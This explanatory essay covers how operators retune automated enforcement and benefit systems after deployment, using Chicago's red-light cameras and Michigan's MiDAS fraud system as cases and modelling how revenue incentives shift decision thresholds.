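# How Operators Retune Automated Enforcement and Decision Systems After Deployment

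## What can be changed after a decision system goes live

Public agencies and companies use automated systems to issue traffic fines, recover benefits, approve medical care and recommend detention. All of these systems have settings, which are values or rules such as a cut-off, a time limit or a list of permitted outputs. Most settings can still be changed after launch, and a small change can alter who gets a fine or loses a payment. For about seven weeks in the spring of 2011, a red-light camera in Chicago that should have ignored vehicles approaching at less than 15 miles per hour reacted to vehicles moving as slowly as 5. The city issued 1,618 citations that it would not have issued at the normal trigger speed. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014), the city's transportation department did not notice at the time and investigated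 only after newspaper reporters raised the issue three years later.

The department was the operator of that system, meaning the agency or company that runs a system and uses its output. The vendor, Redflex Traffic Systems, supplied and maintained the equipment. The City Council was the approving body and authorised the cameras by ordinance in 2003. Reviewers looked at the photographs before a citation went out, and administrative law judges reviewed contested citations. The person affected was the registered owner of the car.

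Retuning is a deliberate change, made after launch, to a setting, rule, check or staff target that alters whom the operator acts against. Nobody has established that the Chicago episode was deliberate, so it is unknown whether it was retuning.

A system's settings matter more as case officers decide less. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large agencies in which system analysts and software designers had replaced the officials who once judged individual clients. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that a computer was making 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions by 2014, and that computers settled about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns Dutch citizens file each year. An engineer who writes a harsh reading of a rule into such a system affects everyone whose case it decides, whereas an official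 who reads the rule that way affects one caseload.

Legal responsibility usually lies with yet another person. Australia's legislative drafters follow the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which requires a law that permits automated decisions to name, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible for them. This is typically a minister or agency head, who may not know that a particular setting exists.

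### One case from data to appeal

An agency that pays a housing benefit might use a system to find people it has overpaid. The system first receives a claimant's declared income, her employer's payroll returns, and her address. The operator can change which sources the system uses, how many months it looks back, and what it does when two records disagree or one is missing.

The system then turns the records into a number. This may be a measurement, like the speed of a car, or a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of an overpayment. If staff wrote the scoring rules by hand, assigning points for factors such as a recent change of address or irregular income, the operator can change the points or drop a factor.

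Operators can also change the threshold, the value a score must reach before the system acts or passes the case on. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes a design in which the model stays fixed and a separate rule converts its scores into decisions, so an operator can change the decisions without changing the model. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) separates thresholds based on predictive performance from thresholds that match staff capacity. An operator using predictive performance might choose the highest threshold that still catches 80 percent of real overpayments, and keep it there regardless of staffing. An operator with enough investigators for 200 cases a month might instead set the threshold so that 200 cases fall above it. If that operator hires more investigators, the threshold drops, and a claimant can then be above it even though her score has not changed.

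A human or automatic check may still remove a case before it affects the person involved. The operator can abolish the check, send only some cases through it, change the evidence reviewers need, or give reviewers a target. Chicago's camera enforcement program had two human checks, one by staff at the camera vendor, Redflex, and another by staff at IBM. The city also required 85 percent of the events Redflex passed on to hold up as violations, and raised the figure to 90 percent for the next vendor, Xerox. Such a requirement encourages reviewers to reject weak cases, though other targets encourage them to let weak cases through.

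If the case is not dropped, it leads to a consequence such as a letter, a repayment demand, or a suspended payment. At this stage, the operator can change the amount, the waiting period, and whether the system acts alone or only proposes an action to an official. The operator can also shorten the list of actions the official may choose from.

The claimant can usually appeal, but the operator often controls the deadline, the paperwork and whether collection stops in the meantime. In Chicago, appeals overturned fewer than one in 200 of the 4.1 million citations the city issued from 2007 through 2013. Owners contested 4.6 percent of the citations, and reviewers reversed 9.6 percent of those. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that, at the time of its review, neither of the two city departments involved studied the hearing results for signs of problems with the programme.

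### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a case in which the operator acts against someone who did nothing wrong or who was entitled to what they asked for. A false negative is a case that the system should have caught but did not. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), however, name outcomes from the perspective of the person affected in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. In their usage, a "positive" decision benefits that person, so a wrongful repayment demand would be a false negative.

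Moving a threshold trades one error for the other. Take 1,000 invented claimants, of whom the agency has overpaid 100 and paid 900 correctly.

| Threshold | Overpaid and flagged | Paid correctly but flagged (false positives) | Overpaid but missed (false negatives) | False positives as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 18 | 40 | 23% |
| 60 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 51% |
| 40 | 95 | 270 | 5 | 74% |

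Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 finds 25 more real overpayments and wrongly flags 72 more people. Lowering it further to 40 finds only 10 more overpayments and wrongly flags another 180 people. At 60, the system already flags most of the overpaid claimants. There are also nine correctly paid claimants for every overpaid one, so even a modest error rate among the correctly paid affects many people. At 40, the system wrongly flags 30 percent of correctly paid claimants, and these people make up nearly three quarters of everyone it flags.

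The best threshold in the table depends on how bad each error is. If a missed overpayment is as bad as a wrongful demand, a threshold of 80 causes the least total harm. A threshold of 60 becomes best once a missed overpayment is about three times as bad as a wrongful demand, and 40 only once it is more than 18 times as bad. Weighing errors this way is a standard method for picking a threshold, but the operator usually chooses the weights. This is a problem because missed money appears in the agency's own accounts, while the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful demand. Cofone and Strandburg expect decision-makers to neglect harm to other people.

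A looser setting does not always produce false positives, though. The drivers who received the extra Chicago citations may well have run the red light at low speed. In that case, the setting changed which violations the city pursued, but the city may have fined no more innocent people than before.

### Drift, retraining and faults

A jump in fines or demands can have causes other than retuning, such as a fault, where equipment or software fails to do what its settings call for. At the intersection of Kimball, Lincoln and McCormick in Chicago, the camera system's detector in the right-turn lane hardly worked for four and a half years. Reporters had found short bursts of citations there that looked like over-enforcement, but the bursts were the few days when the detector worked. The Chicago Office of Inspector General estimated that the city missed as many as 45,444 violations at the intersection.

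At another intersection, two days of high counts in August 2012 coincided with damage to a traffic signal. On the second day, the camera recorded 33 violations before the repair crew finished and one afterwards. The records contain no evidence of a change to the camera itself.

The city retuned the cameras in one documented instance. Redflex had rejected any violation with a recorded yellow light shorter than 3.0 seconds. When Xerox took over, the city told the company to accept yellows as short as 2.9 seconds. Officials cited an industry standard for signal timing that allows a tolerance of a tenth of a second.

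Drift resembles the damaged signal but is usually slower. The world or the data changes, and the results change even though the settings do not. If rents rise and more claimants move house, a score that gives points for a recent move will rise and flag more people at the same threshold. A monitor that watches incoming data can detect this, but it will miss a change in the link between claimants' records and real overpayment if the records look the same. In the tests in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the monitors caught every shift that altered the incoming data and none that altered only the link. This type of monitor would also miss a lowered threshold, because lowering it doesn't change the claimants' records.

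Practitioners have not solved the problem of drift. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops held by a US government standards centre, lists drift among the barriers to monitoring, along with the shortage of confirmed outcomes to test a system against.

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer cases, which can change both their scores and the order in which they rank. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes it from recalibration, which keeps the order and corrects only the probabilities, so that a score of 60 percent comes closer to meaning a 60 percent chance. Both are ordinary maintenance, but either can change the outcome for someone near the threshold. If recalibration raises a claimant's score from 55 to 62 and the threshold is 60, the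 system now flags her, although her rank and the threshold have not changed.

The line between maintenance and retuning is not always clear. Fitting the same model to newer data, with the same goal, is maintenance. If the operator switches the model from predicting whether an overpayment occurred to predicting how much money could be recovered, that is retuning, whatever the engineers call it, because the operator has deliberately changed whom the system picks.

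Failing to update a system can also be a mistake. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* (2025) highlights an investigation by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman into automatic cancellations of income support, a case in which the system had not been updated after the law changed.

### Quiet changes

A change is quiet when the operator does not announce it to the public, the approving body or the people affected. Agency staff may still know about it and have written instructions. An operator can also tell one audience but not another. For example, a council committee may know about a new cut-off that drivers have not been told about.

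*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI models that a company hosts and others use over the internet. It defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The model itself need not change, because the provider can alter the standing instructions, the safety filters or the rule that decides which model answers a request. An operator that builds on such a service may not know that its system has changed. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has put several successive versions behind that name. DeepSeek recorded upgrades in a public change log, but an agency relying on the name would have had to read the log to learn about them.

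Failing to announce a change can cause harm beyond that of the new setting itself. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, points to a statutory rule that an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule or practice if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. The rule seems to protect, for example, a claimant who would have kept two years of payslips had she known that the agency now looked back two years.

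Operators often object that publishing settings helps people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg agree that it sometimes does, but note that an operator can publish its error rates without helping anyone cheat.

### Change, effect and motive

An account of retuning has to establish separately that a setting changed, what the change did, and why someone made it. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

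The change itself is usually the easiest part to show. A contract, a staff instruction or a settings file may record it, and where no record survives, the system's output may reveal it. No surviving document shows anyone lowering the trigger speed in Chicago, but cars moving at 5 miles per hour received citations, which a camera set to 15 would not have produced. The number of events the cameras captured had risen along with the number of citations, which indicated to investigators that the extra citations came from the trigger rather than the reviewers.

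To measure the effect of a new setting, one needs to know what would have happened under the old one. This was unusually simple in Chicago because the system stored each vehicle's speed, so anyone with the data could count the citations below 15. In most systems, the caseload, staff or law changes in the same months, and a simple before-and-after count can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the new setting. An increase in the number of people acted against also doesn't by itself show an increase in false positives, which requires separate evidence.

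The motive for a change is the hardest thing to establish, mainly because it leaves so little evidence. A lower threshold looks the same in the data whether the operator wanted revenue, had hired more investigators, feared blame for a missed case or mistyped a digit. Several people may have agreed to the change for different reasons, and the recorded reason may be the one that sounded best.

Chicago's maintenance records were incomplete because Redflex had kept some of them only on the computers at the intersections, and Xerox erased those computers to reuse them. A technician had inspected the camera on 17 May 2011, in the middle of the seven weeks, and noted no problem with the trigger speed. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the programme to raise the number of violations, but could not rule it out. The financial incentives do not settle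 the question, because the city received the fines but the vendor's fee did not depend on how many there were.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that when a system of middling accuracy makes far more mistakes in one direction than in the other, the decision-maker either chose that balance or failed to think about it, and should have to explain. They do not call this proof, since a lopsided pattern is sometimes right. Criminal courts accept several wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, and refusing food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than granting them to a family that does not. An operator with no such justification for its false positives may have been after money, or may only have been careless, and it is impossible to tell which from the error counts alone.

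## How pay and savings targets shift the threshold

An operator that keeps the money from each case has a financial reason to set its threshold lower than a neutral outsider would. A small model shows how large the gap can be.

Suppose that acting against a real violation does good worth b, and that acting against someone who did nothing wrong does harm worth c. If the probability of a real violation is p, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. A neutral decision-maker, who counts the harm to a wrongly accused person in full, acts when that sum is at least zero, which means when:

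p ≥ c / (b + c)

With b = 100 and c = 300, the threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. The agency therefore sends no demand to a claimant when the chance that it has overpaid her is two in three.

The operator's own accounts contain different entries. It takes in revenue r on every case it acts on and spends k on handling. It loses money on a wrongful decision only if the person contests it and wins, which happens with probability a. It must then refund r, and it may also have to pay a penalty F. Its average payoff from acting is:

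r − k − a(1 − p)(r + F)

This expression omits the harm c, and a wrongful demand that nobody contests brings in as much as a correct one. With r = 100, k = 20, a = 0.05 and F = 0, the operator gains 80 from a case that is certainly a violation and 75 from one that certainly is not, so it profits from every case. The 5 percent is invented but plausible. Chicago car owners contested 4.6 percent of their camera citations, so a would be just under 0.05 if wrongly cited owners contested at that rate and always won.

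The same figures can be applied to the 1,000 invented claimants described earlier, of whom the agency has overpaid 100.

| Threshold score | Correct demands | Wrongful demands | Operator's gain | Net value, counting harm to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 18 | 6,150 | 600 |
| 60 | 85 | 90 | 13,550 | −18,500 |
| 40 | 95 | 270 | 27,850 | −71,500 |

Each step down roughly doubles the operator's gain, and most of the extra money comes from people who owed nothing.

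A penalty can restore the neutral threshold, but it has to be very large. Setting the operator's payoff to zero and solving for p gives a threshold of 1 − (r − k)/(a(r + F)). For this to equal 0.75, r + F must be 80/(0.05 × 0.25), or 6,400, so F must be 6,300, which is 63 times the revenue from the case. Even a penalty of 1,500, 15 times the fine of 100, changes nothing, because the operator still at least breaks even on every case.

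The required penalty falls quickly if more of the wrongful decisions come back to the operator.

| Share of wrongful decisions reversed (a) | Operator's threshold with no penalty | Penalty needed for a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None: it gains from every case | 6,300 |
| 20% | None: it gains from every case | 1,500 |
| 50% | None: it gains from every case | 540 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 220 |

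Even an operator that refunded every wrongful demand would act on any case more than 20 percent likely to be real, because a refund returns the money without compensating for the harm. An operator that shortens the appeal deadline or adds paperwork lowers *a*, and the table shows that this makes a loose threshold more profitable.

The model omits most of what restrains real agencies. A law may forbid action below some standard of proof, whatever the profit. Officials may fear a scandal, and caseworkers may refuse to send a demand they think is wrong. These constraints usually raise the threshold, so the model shows the direction of the financial pressure but cannot predict what a particular agency will do. It also assumes that people pay. The Tax Policy Center's *Increasing Fines Or Fees Is Unlikely To Save State And Local Budgets* notes that governments often collect less than they charge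 and may even spend more on enforcement than they raise, which makes r − k negative and defeats the purpose of enforcing for revenue.

### What each form of payment rewards

How vendors and agencies are paid determines which cases are worth pursuing and who bears the cost of a reversal. They rarely receive a simple sum per case.

| Form of payment | What earns more money | Effect of a reversal on the payee | Likely distortion |
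|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing; less work saves cost | None | Too few cases, or careless checks |
| Fee per ticket | More tickets | None, unless the contract takes the fee back | Doubtful cases |
| Share of savings | Larger refusals or recoveries | Loss of the share, if the contract counts only final savings | Pursuit of expensive claims |
| Penalties kept by the agency | Findings of fraud instead of error | Refund of the penalty | Harsher labels for the same facts |
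| Savings booked in advance | Reaching a total by a date | A gap in the budget | Looser settings when results fall short |

A flat fee, like the one Chicago paid its camera vendor, removes the vendor's reason to inflate the number of tickets, but the operator still has one. A fee per ticket can create a worse incentive than the model predicts. If the vendor keeps its fee after a reversal, its income doesn't depend on p or a, and it profits from any ticket that costs less to process than the fee.

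When a vendor is paid a share of savings, the size of the claim matters most. A vendor that receives 20 percent and spends 20 on each case loses money on claims below 100 and makes more as claims rise above that. Medicare's WISeR contracts pay technology companies this way, giving them a share of the spending they avert. EviCore, a medical review company, has a related incentive under its risk contracts because it gains when care costs less than the agreed amount.

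Penalties have a larger effect. If the agency recovers an overpayment of 100 and also keeps a penalty of four times that amount, its revenue is 500, and the F needed for a threshold of 0.75 rises from 6,300 to 37,900.

When a government budgets for savings in advance, the value of one more case depends on how far the agency is from its target. If the budget assumes 10,000 recoveries and the system finds 6,000, the agency has to find another 4,000 or explain the shortfall. This can create pressure to loosen the threshold, even if staff earn nothing from a recovery. The Australian government budgeted for savings in this way with Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme.

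### Evidence from traffic police and drug seizures

Most of the statistical evidence concerns police officers rather than software. The Urban Institute's *Following the Money on Fines and Fees* reports that US state and local governments collected $16 billion in penalties from people in contact with the justice system in fiscal year 2019.

One of the most detailed studies, *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007), examined speeding stops across Massachusetts, excluding Boston, in April and May 2001. An officer who stops a speeding driver there can issue a fine or a warning, and the town keeps half of any fine. State law caps property tax increases unless a town's voters approve a larger one. In towns where voters had rejected a larger increase, local officers were 28 percentage points more likely to fine a driver they had stopped. State troopers, whom the towns do not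 employ, showed no such response to local finances. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives the increase as 26 percent, rising to 38 percent for drivers from other states.

The probability of a fine also rose with the driver's distance from the court where she could contest it. Nearly tripling the distance added about three percentage points for local officers and six for state troopers. This looks like the variable a in the model, although Makowsky and Stratmann attribute it to the effort an appeal requires of the officer, who has to attend if the driver appeals as far as a judge.

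The earlier study covered only two months in one state, and towns that refuse tax rises may differ from their neighbours in other ways. A follow-up, *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2008), compared each of more than 300 towns with itself over 21 months. Its results were less clear-cut. Police wrote more tickets when voters refused larger sums, but refusal itself had no statistically clear effect, and only 18 towns had experienced one. Where voters approved a small tax rise, ticketing fell.

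Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, followed North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003. Police issued significantly more tickets in the year after local revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. A revenue decline that was 10 percent steeper raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4 percent, which is a much smaller effect than a 6.4 percent rise in the number of tickets. The one-way pattern is perhaps more important, since it suggests that enforcement tightened in a bad year stays tight. A study of California counties from 2004 to 2015 found the same pattern, according to a research review by the Reason Foundation.

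It is unclear, though, how fine revenue would have influenced North Carolina's police. Denning (2015) points out in *We are NOT Ferguson* that the state constitution sends the proceeds of traffic fines to public schools, so the city that employs the officer does not keep them. Counties help pay for schools and so may gain indirectly, but this is a weaker incentive than the one in Massachusetts.

*Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) studies laws that let US police keep property seized in drug cases, and centres on the difference between earning money and keeping it. Baicker and Jacobson matched county budgets to federal seizure records and to state records from five states. When police seized more through the federal programme, counties cut police budgets by at least as much the following year. For seizures under state law, the estimated cut was 25 to 40 cents on the dollar and was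 not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Police responded to how much money they had left after these cuts. Where state law let them keep 10 percentage points more of what they seized, they seized about 19 cents more per resident, and a further 9 cents in states where counties took little back. Together, these increases equal about a quarter of the average of $1.14 per resident. Police in states that let them keep the money also made more drug arrests, with a smaller share for selling drugs rather than possessing them, which would make sense if officers were looking for buyers' cash. The main weakness is that no state's sharing rules changed during the period, so the estimates compare states that may differ for other reasons.

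Recent work mostly supports the view that who keeps the money matters. *Competition or Cooperation?* (Mughan and Singla, 2025) found that when state police wrote more tickets in an area, local police also wrote more if their government kept the revenue, and cooperated if it did not. An earlier Indiana study by the same researchers, which the Reason Foundation also reviews, found that cities that unexpectedly lost property tax revenue increased traffic enforcement only if they had a municipal court that let them keep the fines.

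Elections can have the opposite effect. Su and Buerger (2025), in *Playing politics with traffic fines*, studied 57 California counties over four election cycles and found that traffic fine revenue per resident was 9 percent lower in sheriff election years. The drop was larger in competitive races. The model omits reputation, which evidently matters to some enforcers, at least before an election.

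Ticket counts are a poor measure of how financial incentives change enforcement. *False Proxies for Enforcement Distortions in "Policing for Profit" Research* uses a simple model to argue that arrests and citations have, in general, no meaningful relationship to an enforcer's incentives. If officers watch a road more closely, drivers may slow down, and the number of tickets may stay the same or fall. Harvey (2018), in *Policing For Profit*, found a similar pattern in Saskatchewan, Canada, where the province takes a smaller share of traffic fines in towns above a population cut-off. Accidents were more frequent and more severe in towns just above the cut-off, but the number of traffic stops was no different. Stop counts also would not show that drivers just below the cut-off, where the province kept more, had fewer days to pay and more often paid late, which exposed them to extra fees.

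These statistical studies cannot show what any one official intended. The best evidence of that is a document such as an email. In March 2010, the finance director of Ferguson, Missouri, emailed the police chief to warn that collections would be hard to raise unless ticket writing increased, and mentioned a shortfall in sales tax. The chief answered that the department could aim for a $1.5 million forecast and that new shift schedules would increase traffic enforcement. The department soon moved to 12-hour shifts. The Reason Foundation quotes the exchange from a US Department of Justice investigation.

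The findings may carry over to automated systems. Colgan (2023) warns that the pursuit of revenue may survive a move to new methods of traffic enforcement, and there is reason to expect the incentive to be stronger there. A patrol officer has little to gain from writing one extra ticket because, as Makowsky and Stratmann acknowledge, the officer sees almost none of the money, whereas a manager who lowers a threshold affects the whole budget at once.

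### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency was missing a great deal of fraud before it automated the search. After a surge of claims in the Great Recession, a state audit put the cost of mistakes and fraud at $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Its designers intended it to find fraud without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015.

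When Michigan found that a claimant had committed fraud, it could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Federal guidelines require a penalty of at least 15 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan*. A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 in Michigan, compared with $1,150 at the federal minimum. The penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration, and the fund grew many times over during these years.

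Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of the automatic fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent of them were wrong. Those fraud findings did not stand, but that does not mean all the claimants had received the correct benefit. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on its reversals, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the absence of any overpayment as the reason for only 5 percent of them. Some of the other claimants may have received too much through an honest mistake, in which case they owed the money back but not the penalty. One would expect this distortion when a finding of fraud brings in several times as much money as a finding of honest mistake.

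Many claimants had paid nothing before the agency reversed its finding, and at the time of that report it owed refunds in 13 percent of reversed cases. By August 2017 the total to be refunded had passed $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and, in 2022, to pay $20 million to settle a class action by claimants.

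MiDAS mainly illustrates an incentive built in at launch and is only weak evidence about later retuning. The automatic findings and large penalties were there from the start, and there is no good evidence that anyone later loosened a threshold to bring in more money. The growth of the fund also does not establish why the state built the system this way. Officials had just read that they were missing $260 million, which gave them another reason to want an aggressive system.

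The clearest later change was in the opposite direction, toward lower penalties. The agency's investigations of two kinds of suspected fraud, unreported pay and claims by people who were not unemployed, produced only $36,756 in penalties in 2018 and $372,250 in 2019, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). By December 2023, state auditors were criticising the agency for setting penalties too low and paying benefits to dead people, as WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024) reports.

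### Can payment by results correct under-enforcement?

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that paying enforcers by results could make them work harder and resist bribes. Their argument is persuasive whenever an agency bears the cost of enforcement and gets nothing back, because some payment is clearly better than none. In the model, an operator with r = 0 loses at least 20 on every case, so it never acts, even when a violation is certain.

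The payment is hard to set because raising it by about one unit can turn an agency that does almost nothing into one that pursues everybody. With a = 0.05 and no penalty for error, a payment of 20.25 per case produces the neutral threshold of 0.75. At 20, the operator is willing to act only on cases it is certain are violations, and it breaks even on those. At just over 21, it gains from every case.

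This extreme sensitivity disappears if errors reliably cost the operator money. If every wrongful decision were reversed, the threshold would be 20/r. A payment of about 27 would then give a threshold of 0.75, and even a payment of 100 would lower it only to 0.20. The case for payment by results therefore depends heavily on what happens to wrongful decisions.

The traffic evidence suggests that extra ticketing can make roads safer. In their second study, Makowsky and Stratmann examined extra tickets that resulted from budget trouble rather than from dangerous roads. They estimated that 100 more tickets prevented about 14 crashes and 6 injuries, while the effect on deaths was unclear. Their method assumes that budget trouble affects crashes only through ticketing, so they controlled for spending on road maintenance because a poor town may also neglect its roads. Saskatchewan's accident figures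 also suggest a safety benefit.

But these gains came from enforcement against drivers who, in most cases, had broken a traffic law. The extra tickets in Massachusetts went partly to people who would otherwise have received a warning. In the model, p was already close to 1, so stricter enforcement produced few false positives. An agency that infers fraud from mismatched records cannot assume p is that high, so the crash figures are a poor argument for paying it by the number of findings.

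Beyond some point, stronger rewards may also stop helping even the public they are supposed to protect. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021) uses a theoretical model in which officers divide their time between patrolling and investigating, and finds that as incentives strengthen, crime first falls and then rises.

Some experimental evidence supports penalizing errors. In the published version of the same paper, *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (2025), Adamson and Rentschler had participants play officers and civilians, and varied how severely an officer was reprimanded for punishing an innocent person. Harsher reprimands, which correspond to a larger F, reduced false positives and raised civilians' incomes without changing the amount of crime. The clearance rate, a common measure of police performance, was misleading because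 it was higher when officers performed worse.

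## Traffic cameras: changing what counts as a violation

A traffic camera applies limits that its operator chose in advance, without the discretion a police officer has at the roadside. Changing one of those limits by a tenth of a second can add or remove tens of thousands of tickets, even if the law and driving behavior stay the same. Chicago has made such changes both for and against drivers.

### How a red-light camera decides

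Redflex, which ran Chicago's cameras until early 2014, used sensors under the pavement to detect approaching cars and measure their speed. A car still moving quickly as the light turns red probably won't stop, so the system ignored cars below a trigger speed of 15 miles per hour. Xerox, the next vendor, used radar and a trigger speed of 13 miles per hour. The city and Xerox told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that the two speeds were equivalent in practice because the new equipment worked differently and was in a different position.

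When a car triggers the system, the camera takes two photographs and saves 12 seconds of video. It also records the car's speed, how long the yellow light lasted and how long the light had been red. The camera ignores drivers for a short grace period after the light turns red. Chicago lengthened this period from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds in March 2017, according to the Chicago Department of Transportation's *Red Light Camera Program*.

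The vendor's staff then review the evidence. Under Xerox's rules, the front tyres had to be behind the stop line in the first photograph and the rear tyres past it in the second. Reviewers rejected the case if the car crossed the line but did not continue through the intersection, if they could not read the licence plate, or if the vehicle was an emergency vehicle or part of a funeral procession. IBM's staff checked about 500,000 of the remaining cases a year against the same rules and retyped each plate number to catch mistakes. If they also found a violation, the owner got a $100 ticket.

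An operator could issue more tickets from the same traffic by shortening the yellow light, but this gives drivers less warning and may cause crashes. It could also lower the minimum recorded yellow time it requires to issue a ticket, or shorten the grace period. Those two changes affect only who gets a ticket, not how the traffic signal works.

### How long a yellow light should last

A yellow light should last long enough that every driver who sees it can either stop comfortably or reach the intersection before the red. For a level road, traffic engineers commonly calculate this as:

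Y = t + v / (2a)

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the car's speed and a is the rate at which it slows down. The formula comes from the distance a car needs to stop, which is vt while the driver reacts plus v²/(2a) while the car brakes. A driver closer than that can't stop in time and has to keep going, and covering the full distance at speed v takes t + v/(2a).

Engineers usually assume a reaction time of one second and braking of 10 feet per second squared. A speed of 30 miles per hour is 44 feet per second, so the yellow should last 1 + 44/20, or 3.2 seconds. At 25 miles per hour, it should last about 2.8 seconds.

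Chicago's yellow lights last 3 seconds where the speed limit is 30 mph or lower, and 4 seconds where it is 35 mph or higher. The City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement* says these times are consistent with the recommendations of the Institute of Transportation Engineers, a professional body. WBEZ (2022), a Chicago radio station, checked a ticketed driver's complaint and concluded that 3 seconds was shorter than the institute recommends. By the formula above, 3 seconds is long enough on a 25 mph street, as the city says, but slightly too short on a 30 mph one, as WBEZ concluded. A driver who brakes about 10 percent harder than the formula assumes needs only 3 seconds at 30 mph.

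A 3-second yellow is about 0.2 seconds too short for a few drivers traveling at 30 mph. At that speed, a car needs about 141 feet to stop comfortably but travels only 132 feet in 3 seconds. A driver who is between 132 and 141 feet from the line when the light turns yellow can't stop comfortably or reach the line before the light turns red. Engineers call this range the dilemma zone. A driver who continues from there enters the intersection up to 0.2 seconds after the light turns red, so a grace period of 0.1 seconds covers about half of the zone and one of 0.3 seconds covers all of it.

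The city argues that longer yellows would not help, because drivers would learn to use the extra time. Mahmassani, Schofer and colleagues (2017), in *Chicago Red Light Camera Enforcement*, found fewer violations where the yellow lasted 4 seconds than where it lasted 3, after accounting for traffic and speed limits. But they compared different intersections, not the same ones before and after a change, so drivers might still adapt as the city expects. Two aldermen had wanted yellows of at least 3.2 seconds at camera intersections but settled for no change, according to CBS News' *Chicago Triples 'Grace Period' For Red-Light Cameras*.

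### Chicago's 2.9-second rule

The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the city had not shortened yellow lights at the intersections under investigation, although many drivers had come to believe that it had done so across Chicago to issue more tickets. The cameras could record the length of a yellow but could not alter it, and the vendors' staff could not open the signal cabinets without help from city staff. Work orders showed no sign of such help around the times ticket numbers jumped. Each signal also had a safety device that switched it to flashing red if a yellow fell below 2.7 seconds.

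In February 2014, when Xerox took over, the city lowered the shortest recorded yellow light it accepted as evidence of a violation from 3.0 seconds to 2.9. *City Watchdog Slams Management of Red-Light Camera Program* (Brockway, 2014) reports that, by the transportation department's count, the city issued about 77,000 tickets with a 2.9-second yellow that year, totaling $7.7 million at $100 each.

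The city issued about 572,000 red-light tickets in 2013. At that rate, the 77,000 would be nearly a quarter of the tickets from the seven months the new rule applied. A change of a tenth of a second had such a large effect because the city had set most of its yellows to exactly 3 seconds. Small variations in the electrical supply make a signal run slightly long or short, and Xerox's software cut off extra digits instead of rounding, so it could record a yellow of 2.999 seconds as 2.9. The old threshold was therefore where the readings were most concentrated. The effect of moving a threshold depends on how many cases lie near it, so even a small move can affect many cases.

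The city defended the new rule by citing the tolerance in the industry standard for signal equipment. Transportation commissioner Rebekah Scheinfeld added that drivers could not have noticed the difference and that all of them had entered on red. The inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, largely agreed. In a television interview quoted in Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib’s Red Light Cam Spin*, he said that pretty much all of these drivers had broken the law and that he had seen no evidence of an intent to be unfair.

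This is a good defence of most of the tickets. If a yellow is a hundredth of a second short, a car at 30 mph travels about five inches less before the red, so very few drivers can have been caught because of the difference. The defence is weaker for a yellow that actually lasted only 2.9 seconds, because the dilemma zone grows from about 9 feet to 13.

The equipment standard does not explain why the city changed the rule when it did, because the standard was already in force during the years when the city told Redflex to reject the same cases. Alderman Scott Waguespack asked whether the switch was "a money decision or a safety decision". According to Dardick's *Chicago Won't Refund Tickets Temporarily Issued Using New Standards*, Scheinfeld answered at a council hearing that the department's engineers had advised the switch independently of the finance department, but she did not say who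 gave the order. A critic at the hearing pointed out that the extra money had helped the city reach its projected camera revenue for the year.

The city may also have had a more innocent reason for the change. Xerox's software cut off digits in a way that, under the old rule, would have thrown out cases in which the yellow was a thousandth of a second short, and an engineer could reasonably have wanted to avoid that. The change and its effect are well documented, but no document comparable to the emails from Ferguson, Missouri, shows why the city made it.

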